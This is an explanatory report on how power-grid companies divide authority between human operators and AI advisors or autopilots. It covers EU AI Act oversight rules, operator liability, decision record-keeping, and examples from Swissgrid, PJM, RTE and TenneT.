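It is less clear whether an AI advisor is a safety component. The Act as adopted in 2024 defined a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. For infrastructure, its introductory recitals describe a narrower group of systems that directly protect people, property or the infrastructure itself, but that the infrastructure can function without. Their examples include systems that monitor water pressure.

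The European Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems in May 2026. Under these, infrastructure software must meet all of several conditions to count as high-risk, the first being that it is intended for use as a safety component. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a commentary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls this "a narrow gateway". The guidelines also give practical examples, which the Commission describes as incomplete and open to updates.

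Software that automatically connected reactors to prevent dangerous voltages would probably count as a safety component, but a program that looks for cheaper switching plans for the next day probably would not. Many advisors both protect the grid and reduce costs. In the city with two lines, software that can relieve an overload in time saves money every day by allowing more imports, but its failure after a line trip could cause a blackout. Because the classification depends on intended use, suppliers have a reason to market such a tool as an efficiency aid.

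Suppliers could also try to claim an exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only do preparatory work for a person's assessment. They might argue that an advisor only makes suggestions. The flight-task experiment gives good reason to doubt this argument, because students followed most of the computer's wrong instructions.

Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The article also lists automation bias as a tendency they should stay aware of. Article 26 requires the company that uses the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

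Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each action. Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so a veto or bounded delegation could comply. If software connected a reactor within ten seconds, operators could not stop it in time, but they could disconnect the reactor afterwards and withdraw the software's permission to act. Fully automated load shedding would be harder to defend, because restoring customers' power does not undo the harm the outage caused.

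These duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them for critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI embedded in products that already fall under EU product safety law, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The December 2027 date would apply to most control-room software.

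The Act also has a grace period, and the amendment clarified its scope. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. A supplier could therefore benefit from selling an advisor in November 2027 instead of a month later. The exemption may not last long for an advisor built on a language model, because suppliers often replace these models.

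### What operators risk by following or overruling advice

In the United States, penalties for violating NERC's standards fall on companies and can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. After the 2011 blackout, IID agreed to a $12 million penalty, most of it to be spent on improving reliability, and CAISO agreed to a $6 million one. Individual operators mainly risk discipline, dismissal and damage to their reputation. NERC can also revoke an operator's certificate for wilful, gross or repeated violations of its standards.

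Customers who lose power may find it hard to recover damages. In 2023 the Texas Supreme Court ruled that sovereign immunity, which protects government bodies from many lawsuits, also covers ERCOT. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. Once EU countries adopt it into national law, which they must do by 9 December 2026, people who suffer injury or damage to private property because of a defective AI advisor could claim against its maker. If the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence, a court can presume that the product was defective.

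Operators are especially exposed to blame when they shed load, because doing so immediately harms identifiable customers, while nobody sees the blackout it prevented. After the 2003 blackout, the Task Force called on legislators and regulators to shield companies and individuals from liability suits if they shed load under approved guidelines, and to affirm publicly that such load shedding is not a sign of operator failure.

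This protection depends on the guidelines, which may not cover a plan that an AI advisor has just devised. A company could extend them by specifying when operators may rely on the advisor's calculations and when they may reject its plan without having a better one ready. Suspicious measurements or a call from a crew in the field would be good grounds for rejection. The same protection should cover both choices, because protecting only operators who follow the advice would encourage them to accept advice they doubt.

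The effect of unequal blame could be large. Suppose an operator expects 3 units of blame for following advice that turns out to be wrong, and 10 for overruling advice that turns out to be right. If p is the chance that the advice is right, following it leads to less expected blame when

3(1 − p) < 10p

which is true for any p above about 0.23. An operator who cared only about blame would follow a plan that they thought had a 75% chance of being wrong. These numbers are invented, and most operators also care about keeping the grid running, but the example shows how an employer's reaction to mistakes could add to automation bias.

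Medical research provides some evidence of how outsiders assign blame. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had harmed a patient after receiving an AI's advice on a drug dose. When the AI recommended standard treatment, participants judged doctors who followed the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual treatment, rejecting the advice brought no similar benefit.

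If people judge grid operators in the same way, an operator's riskiest choice is to reject advice that agrees with the written procedure. That could be a problem when the procedure and the advisor rely on the same faulty measurement, because the operator may be the only one who has noticed the fault.

### What a company has to record

Suppose the advisor at Coast recommends switching on the capacitor bank and then opening the tie. The operator approves, the tie opens, and the city's voltage drops to 94.6% because the capacitor never switched on. The first step may never have reached the operator's screen, the operator may have skipped it, or the capacitor's switch may have failed. If the company recorded only the approval and the low voltage, investigators could easily blame the operator in all three cases.

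To tell these explanations apart, investigators need records of each stage of the decision.

| Record | What investigators can learn |
|---|---|
| Measurements, network model and state estimate at the time | Whether the advisor's inputs were correct |
| Software version, settings and instructions to any language model | Which program produced the plan |
| Candidate plans, the checks on them and the results | Whether a better plan was available, and what the advisor left unchecked |
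| The operator's screen, with times | What the operator could have known before deciding |
| The operator's response, reasons and telephone calls | Whether the operator accepted, changed or rejected the plan, and why |
| Commands sent and the grid's response | Whether the equipment carried out the plan |

A company that uses a language model has to store the original output, because running the model again may produce a different plan and the supplier may have withdrawn the version it used. The model's written explanation belongs in the record too, since it may have influenced the operator, but it is weak evidence of how the model arrived at the plan. The simulations the model ran and the results it received are more reliable evidence.

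The records also need a common clock. After the 2003 blackout, investigators had trouble putting events in order because many recorders were not synchronised, and the Task Force recommended making synchronisation compulsory. NERC now requires designated disturbance recorders to be accurate to within two milliseconds. An advisor's log doesn't need that precision, but if its clock is a minute fast, a warning that came before an operator's action could appear to have come after it.

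Companies may also delete records too soon. TOP-001 generally allows them to discard operator logs and voice recordings after 90 days, and the AI Act will require them to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. Both minimums are shorter than the nearly eight months the Task Force took to publish its final report. Investigators usually secure the records of a large blackout at once, so early deletion mainly affects records of near misses, whose importance may not be obvious until later.

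Storage is cheap enough for a company to keep much more. If a snapshot of the grid takes up 50 megabytes and the company saves one every five minutes, a year of snapshots comes to about 5.3 terabytes, which fits on a single hard disk. If the company also records screens and calls, operators may resent the surveillance or speak less freely. The company could reassure them by restricting who can use the recordings and barring their use in routine performance reviews.

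### How well utilities can reconstruct AI decisions

Many electricity companies may be unable to produce such records. An expert told Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, that most utilities could not establish afterwards what information an AI system had used, how it had acted and why. This is thin evidence, since it is one person's judgment and the article covers uses such as demand forecasting and maintenance as well as grid operation.

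An opinion article in Utility Dive makes a similar point about AI that screens computer networks for attacks. In its hypothetical example, a program reduces 10,000 daily events to 500 alerts, and the company has to show an auditor why it was right to dismiss the other 9,500. The article argues that most utilities can't do this today. A control-room alarm filter would create the same problem.

New York State has begun to collect better information on how utilities use AI. On 17 September 2026 its Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to submit, within 60 days, an inventory of every use of AI in their operations, along with their policies and procedures. The order opened an inquiry and contained no findings about the utilities' records, although *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) calls it an audit. The commission's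 concerns include hallucinations, misconfiguration, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, and it plans to compare the utilities' procedures with accepted AI governance frameworks.

The utilities must then report twice a year and state whether each system uses conventional machine learning or generative AI, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The commission's definition of AI covers systems that make recommendations, so a utility must report an AI advisor even if a person makes the final decision.

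The inquiry may still reveal little about control rooms. The AI uses listed in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) are inspections, outage modelling and customer service. The order is also addressed to utilities, but NYISO, which runs the state's transmission grid, answers mainly to federal regulators. An inventory shows which systems a company has, but not whether the company can reconstruct what one of them did on a given night. A regulator could test that by picking a past recommendation at random and asking the company for the complete record within a week.

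### Whether a final human say makes operators take the blame

Critics of human oversight object that giving operators the final say can make them responsible for errors they had no real chance of preventing. Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this in *Moral Crumple Zones*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest person in a highly automated system may absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it.

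In 2018, for example, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television programme on a phone, but found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. Federal investigators also faulted Uber for overseeing its drivers poorly and not guarding against their complacency. The driver bore some blame, but Uber had given a person the tedious job of watching automation that rarely needed help, which Bainbridge had warned about decades earlier.

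Green (2022) examines 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies give false reassurance about flawed software. Green proposes that institutions show that an algorithm is suitable and that the proposed oversight works before using the algorithm. No published grid trial has measured how often operators catch an advisor's dangerous errors, so few grid companies could meet that requirement today.

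Defenders of a final human say can reply that operators sometimes have information the software lacks, such as where a crew is working. Without the authority to overrule a plan, they couldn't use that information to stop it. Removing operators from the decision also doesn't settle who is responsible. Someone still chose the software, its limits and its relay settings, and after an accident it may be even harder to establish who did.

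The reply justifies letting operators overrule an advisor, but not holding them responsible for every error they miss. A company can hold operators responsible for what they could reasonably have noticed with the information on their screens and the time they had. It can hold the managers who approved the advisor responsible for its error rate, its missing data and the number of plans it sends to each operator.

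This division could make operators less careful if they came to see errors as someone else's problem. A company can limit that risk by denying the protection to operators who act recklessly, for example by approving plans without opening them. It would need the screen records to distinguish them from an operator who studied a plan for three minutes and still missed the mistake.

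## Ways of dividing authority, compared

A company can fairly hold operators responsible only for decisions in which they have a real part, and that part varies widely. PJM wants operators to decide and AI to help them. In Switzerland, software orders most of the energy that balances the grid, and operators check its work. A good way to distinguish such arrangements is to look at what happens when the operator or the software does not respond.

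### Operators who decide with AI advice

PJM has publicly committed to the cautious end of the range. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, its chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), wrote that "we're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid" and that the operator's discretion was more important than ever. Khan expects AI to help with planning outages, forecasting, training operators and checking how well power plants follow instructions. PJM already uses a tool called HyperQ to look for gaps in developers' applications to connect new power plants. Staff have far longer to correct a mistake in that work than an operator has during an overload.

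Some research prototypes follow the same principle. Al-Refai and colleagues describe GAIA, a dispatch agent that evaluates the safety of grid actions but leaves the final decision to human dispatchers. If the operator ignores such an advisor, nothing happens, and if the advisor fails, the operator works as before. The arrangement is safe in that sense, but the company gains nothing from advice that operators have no time to read.

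### Five-minute market dispatch

PJM's position doesn't mean that its operators choose the output of every power plant. In the organised electricity markets of the United States, a program does most of that work every five minutes. In simplified form it minimises

Σ cᵢpᵢ

subject to Σ pᵢ = D, and |Σ sₗᵢpᵢ| ≤ Fₗ for every line l

where pᵢ is the output of plant i, cᵢ the price its owner asks, D the forecast demand, sₗᵢ the share of the plant's output that flows over line l, and Fₗ the limit on that line.

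Suppose the city with two lines uses 1,100 MW, imported power costs $30 per megawatt-hour and local power costs $80. With an import limit of 900 MW, the program takes 900 MW from outside and 200 MW from local plants. An operator worried about an approaching storm might change only the limit, lowering it to 750 MW, and leave the program to work out every plant's output. The program then takes 350 MW from local plants, at an extra cost of 150 × $50 = $7,500 an hour.

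Operators can also correct the demand forecast or give a plant an order, called an exceptional dispatch by California's grid company, that departs from the market result. Grids differ in whether routine instructions need an operator's approval. PJM's dispatchers approve each solution before it goes out, and plants follow the last approved one until then. ERCOT's program sends instructions automatically, and operators intervene if they see a reason to.

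Counts of overrides are hard to interpret. The program runs 288 times a day. An operator who adds 100 MW to the demand forecast at 5 p.m. and removes it at 8 p.m. has made one adjustment, but it affects 36 runs, so the override rate for that day could be 0.3% or 12.5%, depending on which is counted. Neither figure shows whether the adjustment helped. The company could rerun the program without it and compare the costs, but if the operator was guarding against a line failure that didn't happen, a sensible precaution would look wasteful.

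This type of delegation works partly because each step is small and the next run can correct it five minutes later. The program also follows explicit rules, so anyone with the same inputs can reproduce its answer. Neither advantage protects against a bad input. If the network model lists an out-of-service line as in service, the program will base its least-cost solution on the wrong network.

### Switzerland's autopilot

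Swissgrid, the Swiss grid company, has delegated some of its balancing decisions to machine learning. The company corrects mismatches between generation and use by paying power plants to produce more or less. Its *Balancing Roadmap* describes two of the products it buys for this purpose. Secondary energy follows an automatic signal every second and reaches full output within five minutes. Tertiary energy is cheaper on average, but Swissgrid must order it at least two and a half minutes before plants begin to change their output, and the change takes another ten minutes. An operator who waits for an imbalance to appear therefore has to cover about the first 12 minutes with the more expensive secondary energy.

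Swissgrid's Optimizer software uses machine learning to forecast the imbalance, then looks for the cheapest combination of products to cover it. It began as an advisor in May 2024. According to Swissgrid, operators were sceptical and hardly used it, partly because it took too much time. The company brought interns into the control centre to increase its use. In spring 2025, Swissgrid turned the Optimizer into an autopilot that activates the energy itself.

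Swissgrid's *BGM Partner Meeting 2025* (2025), a presentation to electricity suppliers and traders, compares the autopilot with operators. By then the autopilot was making 96% of activations.

| | Operators | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in forecast imbalance | 81 MW | 51 MW |
| Projected annual cost | €256 million | €198 million |
| Tertiary and other slow activations | 240 GW | 302 GW |
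| Secondary activations | 192 GW | 139 GW |
| Counter-activations | 51 GW | 56 GW |

A counter-activation is an order in the opposite direction that corrects an earlier one. If the software orders 100 MW of extra output for the next quarter of an hour but the shortfall turns out to be only 60 MW, Swissgrid has to pay for a reduction of 40 MW. The autopilot causes more of these corrections because it orders more energy in advance, but the savings on secondary energy outweigh their cost.

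The realised savings look smaller than projected. The table implies €58 million a year, or nearly €40 million for the part of 2025 in which the autopilot ran. Swissgrid (2026) put the saving for the year at around €20 million. That is still a large benefit, but other conditions were also improving. Suppliers' solar forecasts became more accurate, and the largest power shortfall fell from 1,400 MW in the first half of 2024 to 959 MW in the first half of 2025. All these figures come from the company that built the software.

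The main limit on the autopilot is that it acts alone only "up to a certain threshold", for which Swissgrid gives no figure. Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot* explains that the company uses the slower product first to keep secondary energy available for critical situations. This secondary reserve is also the fallback if the software orders too little or nothing, because the automatic signal calls on it within seconds. Operators then have some time to notice the problem, as long as the reserve lasts. They also check the software's results regularly.

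A rule change in January 2026 tested the forecasts in a new way. Suppliers and traders used to pay a penalty for any imbalance of their own, even one that reduced the national imbalance. Under the new prices, they can earn money by deliberately offsetting it. Suppose the country is 200 MW short and the autopilot orders 200 MW. If suppliers see the shortage and add 150 MW themselves, the grid has a 150 MW surplus.

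Swissgrid warned before the change that its model, trained on two years of history, could not anticipate these reactions. A model trained only on recent data would do better in the few situations where suppliers react, but worse in the rest. The company proposed combining the two types of model and giving operators dashboards, alarms and joint training. The 2025 results are therefore weak evidence of how well the autopilot works under the new rules.

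### Local controllers in France

RTE's local controllers have narrower limits and act faster. *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)* (Parisot, 2025) describes a system that controls a zone of about ten substations on RTE's lower-voltage transmission lines. Central software and the control room set targets for periods from minutes to days ahead. The local controller acts within seconds to meet them, and conventional protection remains as a last resort.

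Automatic curtailment makes wind or solar plants produce less than they could, with the aim of connecting more of them without building as many lines. *Projects for digital flexibilities to optimize the existing and future physical infrastructure*, a 2026 work on France and Japan, explains that it lets local grids accept more of these plants at lower cost.

NAZA uses model predictive control, a conventional engineering method. The controller predicts how flows will develop over a short period, works out the best series of actions and carries out only the first. It then measures the grid again and repeats the calculation, so it can correct prediction errors at the next step.

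*Robust MPC for temperature management on electrical transmission lines* (2018) simulated a controller of this kind in western France. It could use a 15 MW, 30 MWh battery and curtail up to 30 MW of wind at one site. If a line there were overloaded by 20 MW, and each megawatt of charging or curtailment relieved it by one megawatt, the controller could charge the battery at 15 MW and curtail 5 MW. An empty battery would be full after two hours, and the controller would then have to curtail all 20 MW unless operators had found another remedy.

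RTE (2018) described a similar division of work for a set of such batteries. Controllers at each site respond in about a second, while a central controller recalculates their targets about every five minutes. The batteries' combined charging and discharging must sum to zero so that relieving a line doesn't upset the national balance of supply and demand.

The published results for such controllers come mainly from simulations. *Tutorial on Congestion Control in Multi-Area Transmission Grids* (2023) reviews a test of a related method on a model of the French grid with more than 7,000 nodes. The controller curtailed wind only when a line reached its limit, spread the reduction over several wind farms and prevented the overloads. The test shows that the method can work when the model and measurements are good, but not how often a controller on the real grid curtails too much or too late.

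### Giving operators a different task as time runs out

TenneT's researchers have explored how the division of work could change over the day. Koster and colleagues designed three patterns of cooperation, each for a different combination of time pressure and uncertainty.

A day ahead, the program shows several forecasts with congestion in different places. The operator picks two that differ in important ways and asks for plans for each. The program tests the plans for one forecast against the other. If a plan helps in both cases but not enough, the operator asks for additional steps. With many hours left, the operator can delay carrying out the plan and watch whether it remains effective.

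Later, when the forecasts agree more closely, the operator might notice that most of the good plans use the same substation arrangement. The operator settles on that arrangement and asks the program to deal with the remaining congestion. This produces a staggered plan, with further steps ready if conditions worsen. The program repeats its studies as forecasts change and alerts the operator if the plan stops working.

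After a sudden outage there is no time for such exploration. The operator looks at existing plans for that failure, then gives the program at most five minutes to search the affected region for a plan that would also withstand a second failure. If power plants need another five minutes to respond, only five of the 15 minutes allowed by a short-term rating remain for everything else.

The operator makes the decision in all three patterns, but mainly compares possible futures in one, builds a plan in another and narrows a search in the third. If the operator doesn't respond, the program may keep calculating, but it does not switch a line. Koster and colleagues' design therefore makes good use of people's judgment but doesn't solve the problem of an operator who is too busy to respond.

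The wider AI4REALNET project, which includes this research, allows for more delegation. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, define three modes:

- In **AI-assisted full human control**, the software gathers and combines information and may suggest decisions, but the operator carries them out.
- In **joint human-AI decision-making**, both can observe, decide and act, and each has to keep the other informed.
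- In **full AI-based control**, the software performs simple functions by itself, while the operator chooses which functions to use and combines them.

Despite its name, full AI-based control is closer to bounded delegation than to full automation, because the operator still directs the work. If something fails, the system has to fall back to a lower level of automation where people can control individual actions. GridOptions operates only in the first mode, and under the framework, TenneT could explore the others only after the tool had proved reliable, robust and explainable enough.

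The joint mode needs the clearest rules. Suppose a line is overloaded by 100 MW. The operator phones a power plant to cut its output by 100 MW, while the software lowers another plant's output by the same amount. Each action is correct alone, but together they remove 200 MW and leave the grid short of power. The Swiss autopilot faces a similar problem with suppliers. A simple remedy is to let only one party act on a given line at a time and to show on the screen which one.

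Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that no single division of tasks suits every situation. That is a reasonable starting point, but a company still has to decide before an emergency starts who is in charge of each action, and they do not specify which decisions belong in which mode.

### Programs that call the operator when in doubt

Another approach is to let software handle ordinary situations and call the operator when it has low confidence in its actions. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) proposed that an assistant should report its uncertainty and the cause, such as missing data or a poor weather forecast. They wanted the operator to remain responsible.

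One of their examples shows why the timing is difficult. At 7:00, forecasts show possible incidents in two areas. The first is expected at about 9:00, and three remedies would still be available after it happened. The second is expected at about 8:30 and has only one remedy, which the operator must start within a couple of minutes or give up. An assistant that waited until it was sure about the second incident would alert the operator too late, but one that sent an alert for every uncertain forecast would soon exhaust the operator's patience.

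RTE and its partners tested this trade-off in their 2021 competition. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, represented the operator's attention as a budget with a maximum of three units. Each alarm used up one unit, and the budget recovered by 1.5 units a day. When a program lost control of the simulated grid after a valid warning, it received

100 × (1 − |35 − t| / 25) × a

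points, where t is the number of minutes between the warning and the failure, and a is 1 if the program named the right area and 0.67 if it did not. A warning 35 minutes ahead was ideal, because it gave the operator time to study the problem. One that came less than ten minutes or more than an hour ahead did not count. Failing without a valid warning cost 200 points.

The winning program kept the grid running in 16 of 24 week-long scenarios and gave valid warnings in five of the eight that it lost. In the other three, its best warning came only ten minutes before the failure. It raised an average of 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over the whole test, to give useful warning of five failures. Some of the other alarms may have been reasonable, since the program could have gone on to resolve a real problem. But an operator who stopped other work for every alarm would usually have done so unnecessarily.

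A further experiment suggests that calls for help may become harder to time as programs improve. A simple alarm rule gave good warnings in 14 of 24 scenarios when the program in control did nothing, but in only 10 when it actively looked for remedies. Improving the rule by simulating line failures raised these figures to 21 and 13. It is fairly easy to predict that an overloaded grid will fail if nobody acts, but much harder to predict which overloads a capable program cannot fix.

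The 2023 competition required programs to warn of possible line failures in the next hour that they could not handle. RTE (2023) included these alerts in the overall score. Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), the winner's own account, gives the three leading programs similar scores for operating the grid, between 59 and 62, but scores of 61, 49 and 47 for the warnings. A program's skill at running the grid is therefore not a good guide to how well it warns of failures it cannot handle.

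When the organisers replaced the simple simulator with a more realistic one, the Artelys program's score fell from 66 to 62, then rose to 63 after retraining. Artelys sees this as a sign of robustness, which is fair for a change of simulator. But both competitions used synthetic grids, and the 2021 one represented the operator with a number, so the results can't show whether a person would understand a warning and find a remedy in 35 minutes.

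An arrangement based on calls also needs a rule for what the software does if nobody answers, such as continuing with its best plan or moving the grid to a more cautious state. Operators also need another way to detect problems when the software doesn't call, because the winner of the 2021 competition gave no useful warning of three of its eight failures.

### Five criteria for choosing

The time available limits which of these arrangements are possible. Four other criteria help to choose between those that remain: whether people can reverse the action, whether a solver can check it, how much damage an error would do, and whether the decision determines who loses power.

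Some actions are easier to reverse than others, and load shedding is among the hardest. An operator can usually close a switch that the software opened by mistake, and a power plant can return to its earlier output. The wind energy that a controller curtailed in the meantime is lost, but the cost is modest.

A solver check matters most for learned programs. Reinforcement learning normally maximises average reward and gives no firm guarantee against a catastrophic action, so *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) proposes a safety check while the program is running. *Assured autonomy* (2025) argues more broadly for keeping AI within the physical limits that grid operators already enforce, and for building in monitoring and fallback.

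But a power flow can't show that a forecast of the imbalance 15 minutes ahead is wrong. Swissgrid instead has to protect itself by limiting how much the software can order and keeping a faster reserve as backup.

The last criterion differs because it involves a choice of values. Calculations may show that disconnecting 60 MW anywhere in a city would save a line, but not whether the outage should fall on a factory or on several thousand homes. Companies and regulators can make that choice beforehand, for example by excluding hospitals and rotating outages among districts. Software can then carry it out, as relays already do in automatic load shedding. RTE's controllers raise a milder version of the issue, because they determine which wind farms lose output and possibly income.

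| Arrangement | Time it suits | Reversible? | Can a solver check it? | Cost of an error | Decides who loses power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advises, operator decides | Several minutes or more | Depends on the action | Often | Low to very high | It may propose this, but a person chooses |
| Five-minute market dispatch | Minutes | Mostly, at the next run | Line limits yes, demand forecast no | Usually small, unless an input is badly wrong | Not normally |
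| Swissgrid's autopilot | About 12 minutes ahead | Partly, by paying for a counter-activation | Not the forecast | Mostly money, while reserves last | No |
| RTE's local controllers | Seconds | Mostly | Yes, within the zone | Limited by the size of the zone | No, but it affects producers |
| Koster and colleagues' patterns | Five minutes to a day | Usually, for switching | Yes | High after an outage | Not in ordinary switching |
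| Software calls when in doubt | 10 to 60 minutes | Depends on the action | The action yes, the confidence no | High if no call comes | Only if its limits allow this |

Market dispatch and Swissgrid's autopilot do well on most criteria, which helps explain why companies already delegate these decisions. Calling the operator when the AI's confidence is low saves the operator's attention, but it leaves the hardest cases to a human with perhaps half an hour left to act. It suits congestion that builds up slowly better than sudden failures.

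A company should not just add up the answers. Load shedding could pass a solver check and still be the wrong action for software to choose freely. An action that must be taken within seconds may need to be automated even if an error would be expensive.

### One overloaded line, from the day before to the last minute

The city with two lines shows how authority could move between people and software. As before, the city can import 900 MW if someone can take 150 MW off the surviving line within 15 minutes of a failure. It also has a 100 MW steam plant that needs eight hours to start, and gas turbines that can supply 200 MW within five minutes.

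The day before, one forecast puts the city's 6 p.m. imports at 880 MW and a colder one puts them at 1,000 MW. The operator could plan to cover the extra 100 MW with the turbines, but that would leave only 100 MW of turbine capacity for an emergency that requires 150 MW. An AI advisor can reveal this problem by simulating a line failure under both forecasts. The operator, who may know that the steam plant has been unreliable, decides whether to order it by 10 a.m. the next day.

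The operator orders it. In the afternoon the forecast turns colder still, and imports look likely to reach 920 MW even with the steam plant running. The software proposes to start a turbine at 20 MW and will do so in 15 minutes unless the operator objects. An unnecessary start would cost about $1,000 for an hour's power at the earlier prices, plus the start-up cost. That is small compared with the danger of an insecure grid, so giving the operator a veto is sensible here. The turbines still have 180 MW in reserve.

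At 6:10 p.m. one line trips, leaving 900 MW on the other. The software can act alone, but only to raise the output of the listed turbines by up to 180 MW. It sends the orders after 30 seconds, and by 6:16 p.m. the remaining line should be carrying 750 MW. The operator watches the turbines respond and can stop the plan if, for example, a plant reports a gas leak.

Suppose the turbines deliver only 90 MW. The remaining 60 MW must come off the line by 6:25 p.m., and if load shedding takes two minutes, someone must order it by 6:23 p.m. The software calculates how much load to shed and shows which groups of customers the company has approved for disconnection. The operator chooses among them and gives the order.

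| Stage | Who decides | If the software is silent | If the operator is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day before | Operator | The operator tests both forecasts with the usual contingency analysis | A supervisor gets a reminder before the 10 a.m. deadline |
| Afternoon | Software, unless the operator objects | An import alarm prompts the operator to start the turbine | The turbine starts |
| Just after the trip | Software, for the listed turbines only | A separate alarm sounds after one minute, and the operator has nine more to order the turbines | The turbines start |
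| Turbines fall short | Operator, for load shedding | The operator follows the written emergency procedure | A fixed scheme disconnects customers that people selected beforehand |

The software gains authority as the deadline approaches, but only within limits that people set when they had more time. Forecasts usually become more certain over the same period, so the software acts alone when the state of the grid is best known. But in Ohio in 2003 and Spain in 2025, operators had poor information about the grid when they had to act. The software's permission to act alone should lapse if its measurements conflict or the state estimator stops working. The operator would then have to order the turbines.

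The fixed load-shedding scheme is the most debatable part. Without it, the whole city could lose power if an operator fails to respond, but a false signal could cause the scheme to disconnect people for no reason. The company can reduce that risk by requiring two independent measurements of the overload and by having the scheme wait until 6:23 p.m. so that the operator has every chance to act first.

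### The case for delegating more, and for delegating less

Swissgrid's experience is the best argument for delegating more. Its software could have helped operators in 2024, but they rarely had time to use it, so keeping people in charge of each activation meant giving up much of the benefit. Automation also freed operators for other work. The operators' forecasts were less accurate than the autopilot's, off by 81 MW on average compared with 51 MW.

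A company can also delegate authority in steps. Swissgrid can compare its forecast with the outcome after every quarter-hour, more than 35,000 times a year. If the software performs well up to one threshold, the company can raise the threshold slightly and look for new errors, then lower it again if results get worse. This is a more demanding test than asking operators whether they trust the software.

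One argument for delegating less is that it is hard to show that software is reliable in emergencies. Balancing decisions are frequent and usually small, and a fast reserve corrects many of the errors, but emergency switching has none of these advantages. If software handles n independent emergencies without a failure, the company can be 95% confident only that the software's failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below 1% would take about 300 consecutive successes, or 30 years at ten emergencies a year, and both the grid and the software would change many times over those years.

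Even a long record can lose its value quickly, as the Swiss price reform shows. Delegation gives operators less practice, since they now make only about one activation in 25. It also tends to spread. Swissgrid, for example, describes the autopilot as the basis for further automation. Each extension may be reasonable by itself, but automatic schemes can combine to produce a result that nobody studied, as they did in the 2011 blackout in the American Southwest.

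The disagreement depends largely on how well good routine performance predicts performance in rare emergencies. A company can gather some evidence on this without giving the software more authority, by running it silently during real disturbances and simulator drills, recording what it would have done, and comparing that with what the operators did. The records should include cases with a false measurement or a line missing from the model, because the software's good routine results are least likely to hold in those cases.
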